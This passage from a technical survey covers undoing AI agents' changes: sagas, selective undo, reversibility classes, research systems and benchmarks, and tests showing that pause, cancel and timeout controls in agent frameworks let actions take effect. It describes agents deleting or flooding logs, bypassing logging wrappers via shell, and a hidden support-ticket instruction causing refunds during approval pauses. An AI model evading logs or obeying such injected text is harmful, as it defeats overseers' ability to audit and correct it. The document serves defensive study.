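Compensation may not fully restore the earlier state, because other users can see each step as soon as it commits. Suppose a saga books the last room in a hotel, fails to book a flight and then cancels the room. The room is free again, but a traveller who found the hotel full in the meantime has already gone elsewhere.

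A saga deals with a job that fails while it is running. But in the case of the wrongly deleted customer, the deletion succeeded, the job finished, and most of the changes around it were correct. Recent agent systems borrow the saga's compensating actions, but repairing one old mistake also requires dealing with everything that happened afterwards.

### Selective undo and what came afterwards

Selective undo means undoing a past operation while keeping later ones. According to *Baseline*, the result should be what "would have happened" if the operation had never taken place and all the later ones still had. The method in *Baseline* computes the inverse of the operation at the point where it happened, adjusts that inverse for everything that came later, and applies it to the present state as a new operation. The history therefore keeps both the mistake and the repair, which helps anyone who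 later has to explain what happened. Deleting the operation from the history wouldn't achieve the same result, because later operations may depend on it. If the agent created a folder and an employee put a file in it, deleting the folder's creation would leave nowhere to put the file.

The definition assumes that people would have done the same things without the mistake, but Brown and Patterson show that this is not always true. Suppose a user tries to create a folder, gets an error and creates another one under a different name. Replaying the first request on a repaired system would produce a folder she no longer wants, so their system does not replay a failed request once the user has seen the failure. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the repair changes the message's contents, the system cancels the deletion and tells the user.

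Security researchers have gone furthest in tracking later changes. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) introduced Retro, a Linux system that removes an attacker's changes from a computer while keeping those of legitimate users. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) explains Retro with an example in which an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. An administrator then adds an account for Alice to the same file, and Alice logs in.

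Retro keeps periodic copies of files and a graph of which program read or wrote what. To remove Eve's change, it replaces her write with one that writes nothing and restores the password file from an earlier copy. It then reruns the command that added Alice, because the file that command read has changed. It doesn't need to rerun Alice's login, because the login used only her line of the file, which is unchanged. Skipping steps when the data they used is unchanged prevents one repair from setting off hundreds of others.

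Kim reports that Retro repaired all ten attack scenarios in the evaluation. Six needed no human help, two needed someone to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two needed the user to redo some work by hand. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that software can separate entangled changes on a real operating system. Retro slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload.

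Kim limits the approach to systems that capture all dependencies and can repeat each action faithfully. A language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, so rerunning an agent could produce new mistakes. Repeating its recorded tool calls would come closer to meeting Kim's condition, though some of those calls may make no sense once an earlier call has been undone.

### Keeping the undo usable until somebody needs it

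A record of every change is of little use if the agent can delete it. In Kim's example, Eve begins by removing the last hour's entries from the system log. Retro protects against her only if she cannot alter its logs or the core of the operating system. Brown and Patterson put their recorder in front of the mail server, where it saves each request before the server handles it. A recorder inside a badly configured server might miss the messages that the server wrongly rejects.

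*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes tamper-evident records, which show when someone has altered them. This helps investigators, but it can't restore a saved address that has been deleted from the records. For undo to work, the agent must not have permission to change or delete the records.

The company must also keep the records for longer than it takes to discover a mistake. Kim describes the 2011 attack on kernel.org, the website that distributes the Linux kernel. Its administrators were skilled security professionals, but they noticed the break-in only after 17 days. They restored the last backup from before the attack and lost all data since then. If a company kept its change records for only two weeks, it would already have deleted records needed to undo such an attack. *CoAgent* clears the saved data as soon as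 an agent's session commits, so it can handle conflicts between running agents but can't undo a mistake that somebody finds the next morning.

Storage limits how far back changes can be reversed. Kim estimates that a 2 TB disk could hold about a year of Retro's logs for a conference website that generates 4 GB of them a day. At 150 GB a day, the same disk would fill in about 13 days, less time than kernel.org took to notice its attack. Saving only the agent's changes to business records should take far less space than recording a whole operating system.

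A faulty agent can also shorten how long logs are kept without altering or deleting any itself. Retro deletes its oldest logs when it needs space for new ones, so thousands of new changes by an agent stuck in a loop could make Retro delete the logs of the agent's earlier mistakes. Brown and Patterson noticed that an attacker could similarly fill their log with invalid messages. Keeping logs for a fixed period and limiting how many changes an agent can make per hour avoids this problem.

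Lastly, someone has to rehearse the undo before it is needed in an emergency. A script that restores a customer will fail if the company has since added a compulsory field to its customer table. Brown and Patterson reduced the risk of such failures by using the same code to carry out requests in normal operation and to replay them in an emergency, so that everyday use would expose its faults. Even so, their measurements turned up a bug that had filled more than half of the log with garbage data. A useful rehearsal includes edits by other people after the agent's change, because an undo that works on an untouched record may fail on one that has been edited.

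### Classes of reversibility

These requirements can make a deletion reversible, but they cannot recall an e-mail. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | Changes nothing in the outside world | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible (R) | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, setting a flag |
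| Compensable (K) | Has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket that the traveller can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible (X) | Has no compensation, or only at prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data without a backup |

An action is usually called "idempotent" if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Many actions that change state, such as setting a flag, meet that definition, but Zhai and colleagues use the word for actions that only read.

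From these classes they define the reversibility ratio of a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of all available tools)

An agent has a ratio ρ of 6/8, or 0.75, if one of its eight tools sends e-mails, another pays invoices, and the other six only read data or make exactly reversible changes. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of *n* actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* that are costly or impossible to undo, or 25 out of 100 in this case. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that reads 99 records and sends one e-mail has the same ratio as one with the same tools that reads one record and sends 99 e-mails. Because the ratio counts only the tools available, a company planning for recovery should also count the actions the agent actually takes.

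Their main argument is that only better tools, not a better model, can make a completed action easier to undo, for instance by adding a cancellation function. The deleted customer record, for example, can be restored if the database saved a copy but not if nobody did, although the agent's action is the same in both cases.

An action's reversibility class can also change after the action. Deleting a newly created file exactly reverses its creation until an employee writes in it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes, from R0 to R4, and treats reversibility as a "declared recovery contract". If a class depends on saving the earlier state, the label is correct only where the deployed system saves that state.

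Zhai and colleagues designed a rollback method for users who change their minds while an agent is working. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, then reverses or compensates everything the agent did from that point on. They prove that this is optimal under their assumptions, but only among plans that undo everything after a single point in the agent's history. If the first of the 3 wrong changes in the snapshot example was the tenth of the agent's 120 and was compensable or irreversible, the method would reverse or compensate 111 changes to correct 3. As printed, the algorithm also applies the undo steps from oldest to newest, which can leave the wrong final value when two steps changed the same field.

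The compensable class covers very different outcomes. A supplier that receives a duplicate payment may return all of it, which makes the payment fully compensable apart from the delay. A flight cancelled for a fee is partly compensable. A disclosed medical record is non-compensable, because no later action makes the recipient forget it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) quantifies these differences by having a person who knows the business score each tool between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps its full score, partial compensation loses some of it, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a plan with steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0 scores 0. Averaging would give about 0.62 and hide the step that nobody can undo.

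These scores measure only how fully someone could recover. *Can You Undo It?* warns that even a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives. If an agent wrongly cancels a patient's appointment, the clinic can book another, but the patient may have been ill for two more weeks by then.

### Messages, disclosed data and payments

For effects that nobody can take back, the remaining options all come before the commit point: delay, staging and prior approval.

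Delaying an action gives someone time to cancel it. Brown and Patterson's system delayed failure notices. When a wrongly configured server rejected a message, the system told the sender at once that delivery had failed for now, and typically waited four hours before sending the final notice. If the administrator fixed the server within that time, the message went through. After the final notice, the system would not deliver the message even if the server was repaired, because the sender might already have acted on the failure. A company could similarly hold an agent's outgoing e-mails for ten minutes. This suits newsletters better than urgent warnings, where the delay may do more harm than an occasional mistake.

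In staging, the agent drafts an e-mail or adds an invoice to a list, and a separate program with its own credential sends the e-mail or makes the payment. Until that program acts, a mistake is only an entry in the company's own database, and the undo rule applies to it. *CoAgent* combines staging with a fixed order of work. It marks external e-mails and payments as unrecoverable and blocks them until every agent earlier in the order has committed. This prevents an agent from e-mailing a customer about a booking that another agent's work is about to invalidate, but it does not stop an e-mail that was wrong from the start.

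Prior approval requires a person to approve an irreversible step before the agent takes it. The person needs to see the actual recipient and content, because an agent that has confused two customers will describe its message to the wrong one as correct. In Zhang's runtime, each approval to send sensitive data covers one agent, one recipient and one exact piece of content, and it can be used only once. Kang and colleagues include a much weaker version in *POLAR*. It searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent and approves the action if it finds one, so a "yes" to an earlier question could release a payment. They report no verified comparative results for this version.

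Blocking risky actions outright can lower an agent's task performance, as Kang and colleagues found when they gave six models simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and refused any action with a recovery score below 0.80. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The weakest models gained most on the airline tasks, while the strongest model's average on the shop tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. These scores measure completed tasks and are weak evidence of how much harm the refusals prevented. The results suggest that a company should reserve refusals and approvals for the few actions that need them, because otherwise capable agents will often be unable to finish legitimate work.

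Some remedies remain after the commit point, but they depend on other people. Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible. That is true of money sent to a fraudster, but a regular supplier will usually return a duplicate payment. If an e-mail goes to the wrong customer, the sender can follow it with a correction and an apology. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate ordinary applications through their screens. Before a rollback, the system shows the user which effects it cannot compensate for automatically, so that nobody mistakes a partial repair for a complete one.

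Disclosing data is the hardest kind of change to repair. If the agent shared a link instead of a file, the company can withdraw access from anyone who has not yet opened it. If the agent revealed a password, the company can change it so that the old one no longer works, but it cannot replace a customer's address or diagnosis in the same way.

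## Experiments and working systems that undo agent changes

Undoing an agent's mistake requires a record of the change, a way to reverse it, and a reason to start the reversal. Researchers have built systems that provide these for AI agents, and some companies sell such systems. The designs differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to an AI model.

### Preparing the reversal

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) prepares the reversals before the agent acts. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. A language model drafts itineraries until the user accepts one. The software then turns the itinerary into a saga, a sequence of five bookings, each paired with a compensating action that is usually a cancellation. If the train to Cologne is full, the software cancels the Berlin hotel and then the outbound flight, and the model replans the affected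 part of the trip.

The software also logs what each booking needed and returned, including the reference number, so it can cancel a hotel even if the agent that booked it is no longer available. However, Kang and colleagues note that SagaLLM relies on a language model to generate the recovery logic, so a wrong compensating action would already be in the plan before the first booking.

Many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no plan from which to prepare a rollback. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead uses a log of what the agent did. Software wrapped around each tool writes a log entry before the call and updates it afterwards. During a rollback, ordinary code reads the log from newest to oldest, finds the tool that offsets each call, and fills in its inputs. To offset a flight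 booking, for example, it calls the cancellation tool with the confirmation number from the airline's reply.

RAC first looks for this pairing in the developer's settings and in the tool's own definition, where the tool's maker can name the tool that reverses it. If neither has it, RAC queries a language model. If that also fails, RAC treats the call as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that stopping with an error would interrupt harmless calls, such as printing a line of text, which have no inverse and need none. But the same rule applies to an e-mail tool that can't recall messages, so a rollback would skip the e-mail without warning. It would be safer to list every call without a known inverse and let a person decide which ones matter.

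Restate, a company whose software keeps multi-step programs running through crashes, recommends a rollback method that doesn't use a model. The developer writes a compensating action for each step, and the program adds that action to a list when it reaches the step. If a later step fails permanently, the program runs the listed actions in reverse order. This works only for tools the developer anticipated.

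### Starting the undo

A prepared reversal still needs a trigger, which in RAC is usually a tool error. The software retries if the error looks temporary, asks a model for an alternative tool, and rolls back if both attempts fail. But when an agent deletes the wrong customer, the database reports success, so there is no error to trigger a rollback. RAC lets developers write a prompt that has a model look for semantic mistakes, but the undo then depends on that model noticing them.

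In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) present a team of language-model agents that repairs faults in cloud services. As Kang and colleagues describe it, each attempted repair is a transaction with a checkpoint, and an undo agent keeps a stack of the executed actions and reverts them newest first. The system measures the outcome as a single number for the severity of the fault and uses it to decide whether to keep the repair. This enforces transactional no-regression, which means that a repair may not leave the system worse than before.

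Suppose an online shop is failing on 10% of requests, and an agent restarts the wrong service, raising the failure rate to 40%. That increase is enough to start the undo, even though every command succeeded and the agent may be sure it chose the right fix. The method suits faults that show up in a measurement like the failure rate, which one missing customer among 20,000 would barely change.

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) avoid the need for a reversal by keeping bad work out of the results. Their agent analyses data in cycles of exploring, running code and validating. If a cycle fails validation, the software leaves that cycle's files out of the workspace and its messages out of the agent's memory, and the agent tries again.

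Part of the validation tests whether the agent's code rests on evidence. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each token, a short piece of text, and the confidence in a passage of *n* tokens is:

confidence = exp((ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.6. The software calculates confidence twice for important pieces of code, with and without the agent's findings about the data. If the findings make little difference, the agent may have written the code from habit, so the software restarts the cycle. It uses a small separate model for the calculation because the large commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Errors when the code runs and a language model's critique of the work can also trigger a retry.

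POLAR, the scoring system by Kang and colleagues, acts even earlier. It blocks an action if it cannot build an adequate reversal from inverses that a person has declared. It never carries out the reversal, and Kang and colleagues call the sequence of inverses it produces "an auditable structural hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed".

With Rubrik's Agent Rewind, the customer decides whether to undo an agent's changes. Rubrik says the product traces those changes to the prompts and plans behind them, and that customers can then restore the affected files, databases and settings from protected copies. Rubrik's description of its own product is not evidence of how often such restores succeed after an agent's mistake.

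| System | Who records the change | Who writes the reversal | What starts it | Where an AI model is involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | The software around the agents | A model, before the first action | A failed step or failed validation | Writing the reversal, validating |
| STRATUS | The undo agent, in a stack | The undo agent, from the stack | A worse severity score | The undo agent belongs to a model-based team |
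| RAC | Software around each tool | Developer or tool maker, otherwise a model | A tool error, or a model's finding | Finding missing reversals, choosing alternatives |
| Agentic Transaction | A workspace that only adds versions | Nobody, because failed work stays out | Failed validation | Validating |
| POLAR | The database and the log of tool calls | A person, but nobody runs it | Nothing, because it only blocks | None in the tested gate |
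| Restate's pattern | Restate's software | The developer | A step that fails for good | None in the undo |
| Agent Rewind | Rubrik's software | Nobody, because it restores copies | The customer | None needed to restore a copy |

### Results against other methods

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems from a benchmark called REALM and compared it with four language models working alone. In one problem, a family must be home near Boston for dinner at 6 p.m., somebody has to watch the oven, and several people need lifts. At 1 p.m. the father reports that his flight will land three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke four of the stated conditions. It left the turkey unattended, allowed half an hour for the hour-long drive to the airport, cut the time for side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30.

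SagaLLM kept each person's position and the conditions in storage outside the model. Two validation agents, one for travel and one for cooking, worked with short contexts so they would not lose track too. After the delay, the system returned everyone to their last saved state and replanned from there. This is useful evidence that models need an outside record. But the rollback changed only a schedule, and no airline or hotel had to cancel anything.

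Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary LangGraph agent, with and without written instructions on recovery. They modified SagaLLM because its published code failed when they ran it, so their results may not represent the original. All the main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three runs per problem.

On simulated customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, RAC succeeded in 99% of runs, SagaLLM in 100% and the ordinary agent in 45%. Runs also counted as successes if the agent passed the customer to a human for the right reasons. When only finished tasks counted, the success rate was 99% for RAC and 2% for SagaLLM. RAC used 176,000 tokens and SagaLLM used 100,000.

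The researchers then added three scenarios with failures that the agent's instructions did not mention:

| Injected failure | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

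The flight scenario is the clearest test of undoing, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC did best, failing once in three attempts. When Perera and colleagues repeated the scenario with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four methods failed every time, which they suspect was due to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but these results don't suggest that better reasoning makes recovery reliable.

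Recovery can also make too many changes. With its usual limits removed, SagaLLM replanned ten times in the permanent-breakdown scenario, using 5 million tokens and taking about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. In a live system, each of those actions would have been a real cancellation or refund. An undo program, like the agent, needs a limit on how many changes it can make.

Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier repair agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which agents repair faults in cloud services. These results show that undoing failed attempts can help an agent reach a successful repair, but they don't measure how completely each undo restored the system.

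Sun and colleagues tested their agent on 104 data-analysis tasks from the KramaBench benchmark. It scored 74.6%, while Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same language model, Qwen3.5-397B. Their agent took an average of 22.8 coding steps, compared with 9.4 for Claude Code. On tasks using environmental data, leaving failed steps in the workspace and memory lowered their agent's score from 90.0% to 78.3%. This supports cleaning up an agent's failed work before it resumes.

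In one set of airline tests with a small model, POLAR's full gate raised the average task score by 0.080. A restricted version, which recognised no inverse for any airline change and so refused nearly all of them, raised it by 0.087. The gain may therefore come from blocking a weak agent's actions rather than from judging which ones can be reversed.

### Lost replies and half-finished changes

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested what happens when an outside service makes a change but its reply never arrives. They ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault. This let them separate agents that could not do the task from agents that could not recover. Their main measure is:

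conditional recovery rate = runs that succeed both with and without the fault ÷ runs that succeed without it

In 2,880 such pairs with two small Llama models, the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when no fault occurred. When the reply was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could handle otherwise. The simplest method, retrying after an error, repeated the external change in 53.3% of runs. If the agent were renewing a subscription, for example, that repeat would charge the customer twice.

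Newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about four-fifths of the tasks without a fault, but recovered in only 21% and 22% of those cases when they tried again. Recovery depended much more on the outside service. Sah and colleagues attached a unique key to each request so that a service could recognise and ignore repeats. This raised recovery across the two newer models to only 33%, because most services did not check the keys. When every service checked them, recovery reached 97%.

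These percentages depend heavily on the choice of services. There were only 12 tasks, and in five of them the Llama agents made a duplicate every time they retried. A company whose suppliers all recognise repeated requests would see far fewer duplicates. In other settings too, a better service contract can prevent a mistake that a better model still makes.

Interruptions in the middle of a change were harder to recover from. In four tasks with several steps, neither simple retries nor request keys recovered any runs. Checking the state of the service before trying again recovered 26% of runs, all in one task. In that task, the agent could see that the new version was already running, so it skipped the installation and switched the traffic over. In a Git task, a leftover lock file blocked every further command. In a storage task, the half-finished upload did not appear in the ordinary listing,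 so the agent uploaded the data again.

*UndoBench* mostly tests whether an agent can safely continue, rather than whether its actions can be undone. Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because the benchmark gives recovery methods no prepared inverses, which sagas require. They left out checkpoints because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment company's systems.

### Agents that are wrong about their own actions

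The important test of independent rollback is whether it works when the agent has a false belief about what it did. None of these six papers reports a test in which an agent wrongly changed an outside system and had a false belief about the change, and another party then undid it.

*UndoBench* comes closest. An agent that sees a timeout after a successful payment may believe the payment failed. But the false belief comes from a single lost message, and the agent sees an error that serves as a warning. Sah and colleagues leave Byzantine faults, in which a component gives false or conflicting information, to future work.

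Models lost track of past events in Chang and Geng's experiments. After a traffic alert in a wedding-planning problem, DeepSeek R1 wrongly rewrote where one guest had been. SagaLLM's stored positions are meant to catch such an error, but a guest's position in a plan is much easier to correct than a payment. Sun and colleagues injected no faults. Their agent made its own mistakes in analysis, which stayed inside the workspace. Perera and colleagues injected tool failures, which the tools reported as errors.

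RAC's log may stay reliable even if the agent believes something false, because the software around the tools writes it rather than the agent. The log would still be incomplete if the agent could reach a system by another route, such as a shell command that bypasses the wrapper. It would also be at risk if the agent could edit it where the runtime stores it.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Experimenters could give an agent false tool results while it edits a database, let other users edit the same records, and then hand the log to a separate recovery program that cannot question the agent. They would then check whether the program had removed the wrong changes and kept the other users' work. Repeating the recovery with the agent's help would show how much the agent's false belief adds to the failure rate.

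The lack of such tests fits the survey by Ding and colleagues, which found that rollback was the rarest capability. The survey included benchmarks, studies of failures and older work on memory as well as agent systems, so the proportion of works with rollback is not the proportion of agents whose changes somebody can undo. It also defines recoverability as the ability to roll back what an agent has derived from its memory and the decisions this affected. A paper could therefore count for restoring an agent's memory without involving any outside system.

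There is even less evidence from everyday use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists rollback among the recommended practices for agents. It found that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test set-ups, and includes only one study of agent applications in production.

### Reversals written by a model

The argument for letting a model write the reversal is that it can cover more tools. A company may connect an agent to hundreds of tools, and few of their makers have specified a compensating action. Without a model, someone would have to write and maintain one for each tool, and the agent may combine tools in ways nobody expected. A model can read the tools' descriptions and work out that a cancellation tool undoes what a booking tool does.

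In Perera and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as having a person supply the pairs. In the main results, both arrangements succeeded in every run on the five REALM problems and the two machine-breakdown scenarios. However, most tools in these tests had an obvious counterpart, and the researchers did not report the comparison for the flight scenario.

A model-written reversal can also run successfully and still be wrong. RAC marks a change as compensated once the compensating call returns without an error. If the model picked another passenger's confirmation number, the airline would accept the cancellation and the log would show a completed rollback, but that passenger's booking would be cancelled by mistake and the booking meant to be cancelled would remain.

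The remedy is to check the outside system after the reversal. If the agent deleted customer 20318, a separate program can read the restored record and compare it with the copy saved before the deletion. For a refund, it can look up the amount and recipient in the bank's records. The program needs only read permission, and it should not rely on the model that wrote the reversal, because that model could repeat the same mistake. Sah and colleagues checked their experiments similarly, by inspecting the final state of each system and the history of requests it had received.

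A check can reveal a bad reversal but can't always repair it, as the locked Git repository showed. It is better to find the error before an emergency, and POLAR's rules suggest a way to do this. A model may draft a reversal for a tool, but the software ignores the draft until it has been promoted from provisional status. A company could let a model draft reversals for all its tools, have someone who knows each system test them on a copy, and approve only those that restore the right data. Common tools would then not need a model during an emergency, though an unfamiliar tool would still need a person.

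## Measurements of pause, cancel and timeout controls in agent software

Undoing an agent's changes is much harder while the agent is still making new ones. Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agent runtimes, therefore include controls for stopping the agent: a pause that waits for a person's approval, a cancel command and a timeout. An operator who rejects an action during a pause will assume that it did not happen. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this assumption on six open-source frameworks in July 2026 and found that at least one control in each failed to stop an effect.

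### Four conditions for a real stop

Khan defines a real stop by four conditions:

- **Approval:** no effect that needs approval happens between the pause and the person's decision.
- **Rejection:** an effect that the person rejects never happens.
- **Resumption:** each effect happens at most once, even if the runtime repeats part of its work.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the runtime has reported the stop, the run causes no further effects.

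An effect counts as having happened at its commit point, so a tool may keep computing after a stop without breaking any condition, as long as nothing reaches the outside world.

No framework has a formal specification that guarantees all this. Khan infers it from the controls' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that the whole run waits. Khan therefore describes the findings as mismatches between expected and actual behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

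### Test programs without a model

Each test is the smallest program that can show one failure. Ordinary functions or a fixed script replace the model, and an "effect" is a line the program writes to a log at the commit point. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, so every test has a yes-or-no result. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework and version | Parallel action runs during a pause | Action repeats after resumption | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a timeout |
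|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No prior approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but the timeout is reported late |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests this small can establish that a failure exists and what causes it, but not how often it occurs in practice. Because the tests involve no model, the failures cannot come from an agent misunderstanding or resisting the stop.

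### A parallel action during an approval pause

Suppose an agent decides to close a customer's account and email her that it is closed. The runtime starts both actions in the same step.

- 10:00:00: The account closure needs approval, so that branch of the work pauses.
- 10:00:01: The other branch sends the e-mail.
- 10:00:30: An employee rejects the closure. The account stays open, but the customer has a message telling her otherwise.

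All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action failed this test. The tested version of CrewAI asked for human feedback only after the tool had run.

Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to test which effects a pause holds back. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 363 effects that came after the request on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 on parallel branches that were due in a later step. An approval request placed directly before an action therefore holds that action, but not anything else the runtime has started in the same step.

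An employee who decided faster could not stop the parallel action, because it finishes before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the decision. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

### A repeated action after resumption

In the next failure, the person's approval triggers the mistake. For example, a workflow step might charge a customer's card and then request approval to ship the goods.

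- 10:00:00: The tool charges the card.
- 10:00:01: The runtime saves its state and waits for approval to ship.
- 10:05:00: An employee approves.
- 10:05:01: The runtime runs the step again from its beginning and charges the card a second time.

Both language versions of LangGraph repeat completed work when they restart, and the documentation describes the restart. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK keep a record of completed work and passed the test. Wu and colleagues caused similar repeats by crashing agents at the worst moment, but LangGraph can repeat work without a crash.

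### An effect after cancellation

Suppose a tool is publishing a new price list when somebody notices that the prices are wrong.

- 10:00:00: The tool starts publishing on a worker thread, a separate line of work inside the same program.
- 10:00:05: The operator cancels, and the runtime reports that the run has ended.
- 10:00:08: The thread finishes, and the wrong prices go live.

Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool, which regularly hands back control, but not a thread that is busy with a blocking operation. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept running, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt them. Whether cancelling works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote a single tool, which the operator is unlikely to know.

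Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, found the same fault in Crewroom, a desktop agent runtime that Joshi built. Pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and made its change. This is one developer's test of one program, but it shows another way an agent can receive false information about its own actions.

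A "cancel" control may also be designed to let actions finish. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the documentation of another open-source agent framework, lists separate modes for stopping immediately, after the current model call, or after all current tool calls. The last mode is meant to ensure that the tools' effects are complete, which is sensible for a half-finished upload but would also let a payment to a fraudster go through.

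### An effect after a timeout

Timeouts fail in much the same way, except that nobody has to press anything.

- 10:00:00: A tool starts a payment with a limit of ten seconds.
- 10:00:10: The runtime reports that the payment timed out.
- 10:00:12: The payment goes through.

Anyone who treats the timeout as a failure may pay a second time. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set the limit in the surrounding program. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the tool still took effect. OpenAI's SDK does not allow its timeout on synchronous tools because it could not interrupt them, which is inconvenient for developers but prevents false timeout reports.

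Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but the other three failures still occurred. A parallel action ran while the workflow waited for a decision, and actions still took effect after cancellations and after timeouts. Temporal documents its behaviour on cancellation and timeouts, and it does not claim that waiting for a decision pauses parallel work, so Khan does not count these failures as broken promises.

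### How often models produce the risky plan

The parallel failure occurs only if a plan puts a consequential action in the same step as another action. Khan wrote ten tasks, gave each to models from five developers about 100 times, and counted how often a model called the tool that would need approval in the same step as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it used that tool, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4-flash in none.

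The rates behind these averages varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o produced the plan in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task and never in a transfer task, where Claude produced it in 34. The rate also depended on how Khan accessed the model, and was close to zero for Llama through an intermediary service. Through that service, Llama never called two tools at once, even in a control test with only harmless tools, which explains the low rate.

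Khan tested whether such plans lead to real effects by connecting live models to LangGraph and running three of the tasks that had produced the plans. The consequential action happened during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

Every run that contained the risky plan ended in this failure, but the test set-up largely guaranteed that by putting the approval request on one branch of the workflow and the consequential action on a parallel one. If a developer put the request directly before the action, that action would not run without approval. The figure of 215 therefore measures how often models produced a plan that this arrangement could not stop, not how often approval gates fail to block the action they guard.

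Results on tasks that Khan did not write suggest a lower risk in ordinary work. In 431 turns with tool calls from τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service episodes, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel, then made changes one at a time. Of 71 batches that included a change, none also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put several changes in one batch in 9 of its 52 cases, while Claude never did.

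The risk rises sharply when a job consists of two separate effects, such as releasing software and announcing it. GPT-4o started both effects together in all 500 runs of five tasks that Khan had chosen because they have this structure. The risk also rises sharply under attack. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, four models produced the risky plan in 121 of 400 runs, and all 121 refunds went out during the pause. A company that has never seen its agent fail this way may not have given it the kind of work that triggers the failure.

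### Public reports and later versions

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents reported by other people. Six concern repeated actions, five the handling of parallel approval requests, and two cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex task ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. None describes a parallel action that took effect while someone was deciding on an approval request, so the only evidence of such an effect comes from experiments. Operators might not notice this failure, or might blame the tool, but that is speculation.

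LangGraph's maintainers merged a partial fix for single approval requests and closed three related bugs in January 2026. An issue a maintainer opened about simultaneous requests was still open in July. Khan separately reported that a crash while LangGraph was saving its state could make it repeat an action. Several other developers reproduced this on different operating systems and proposed fixes.

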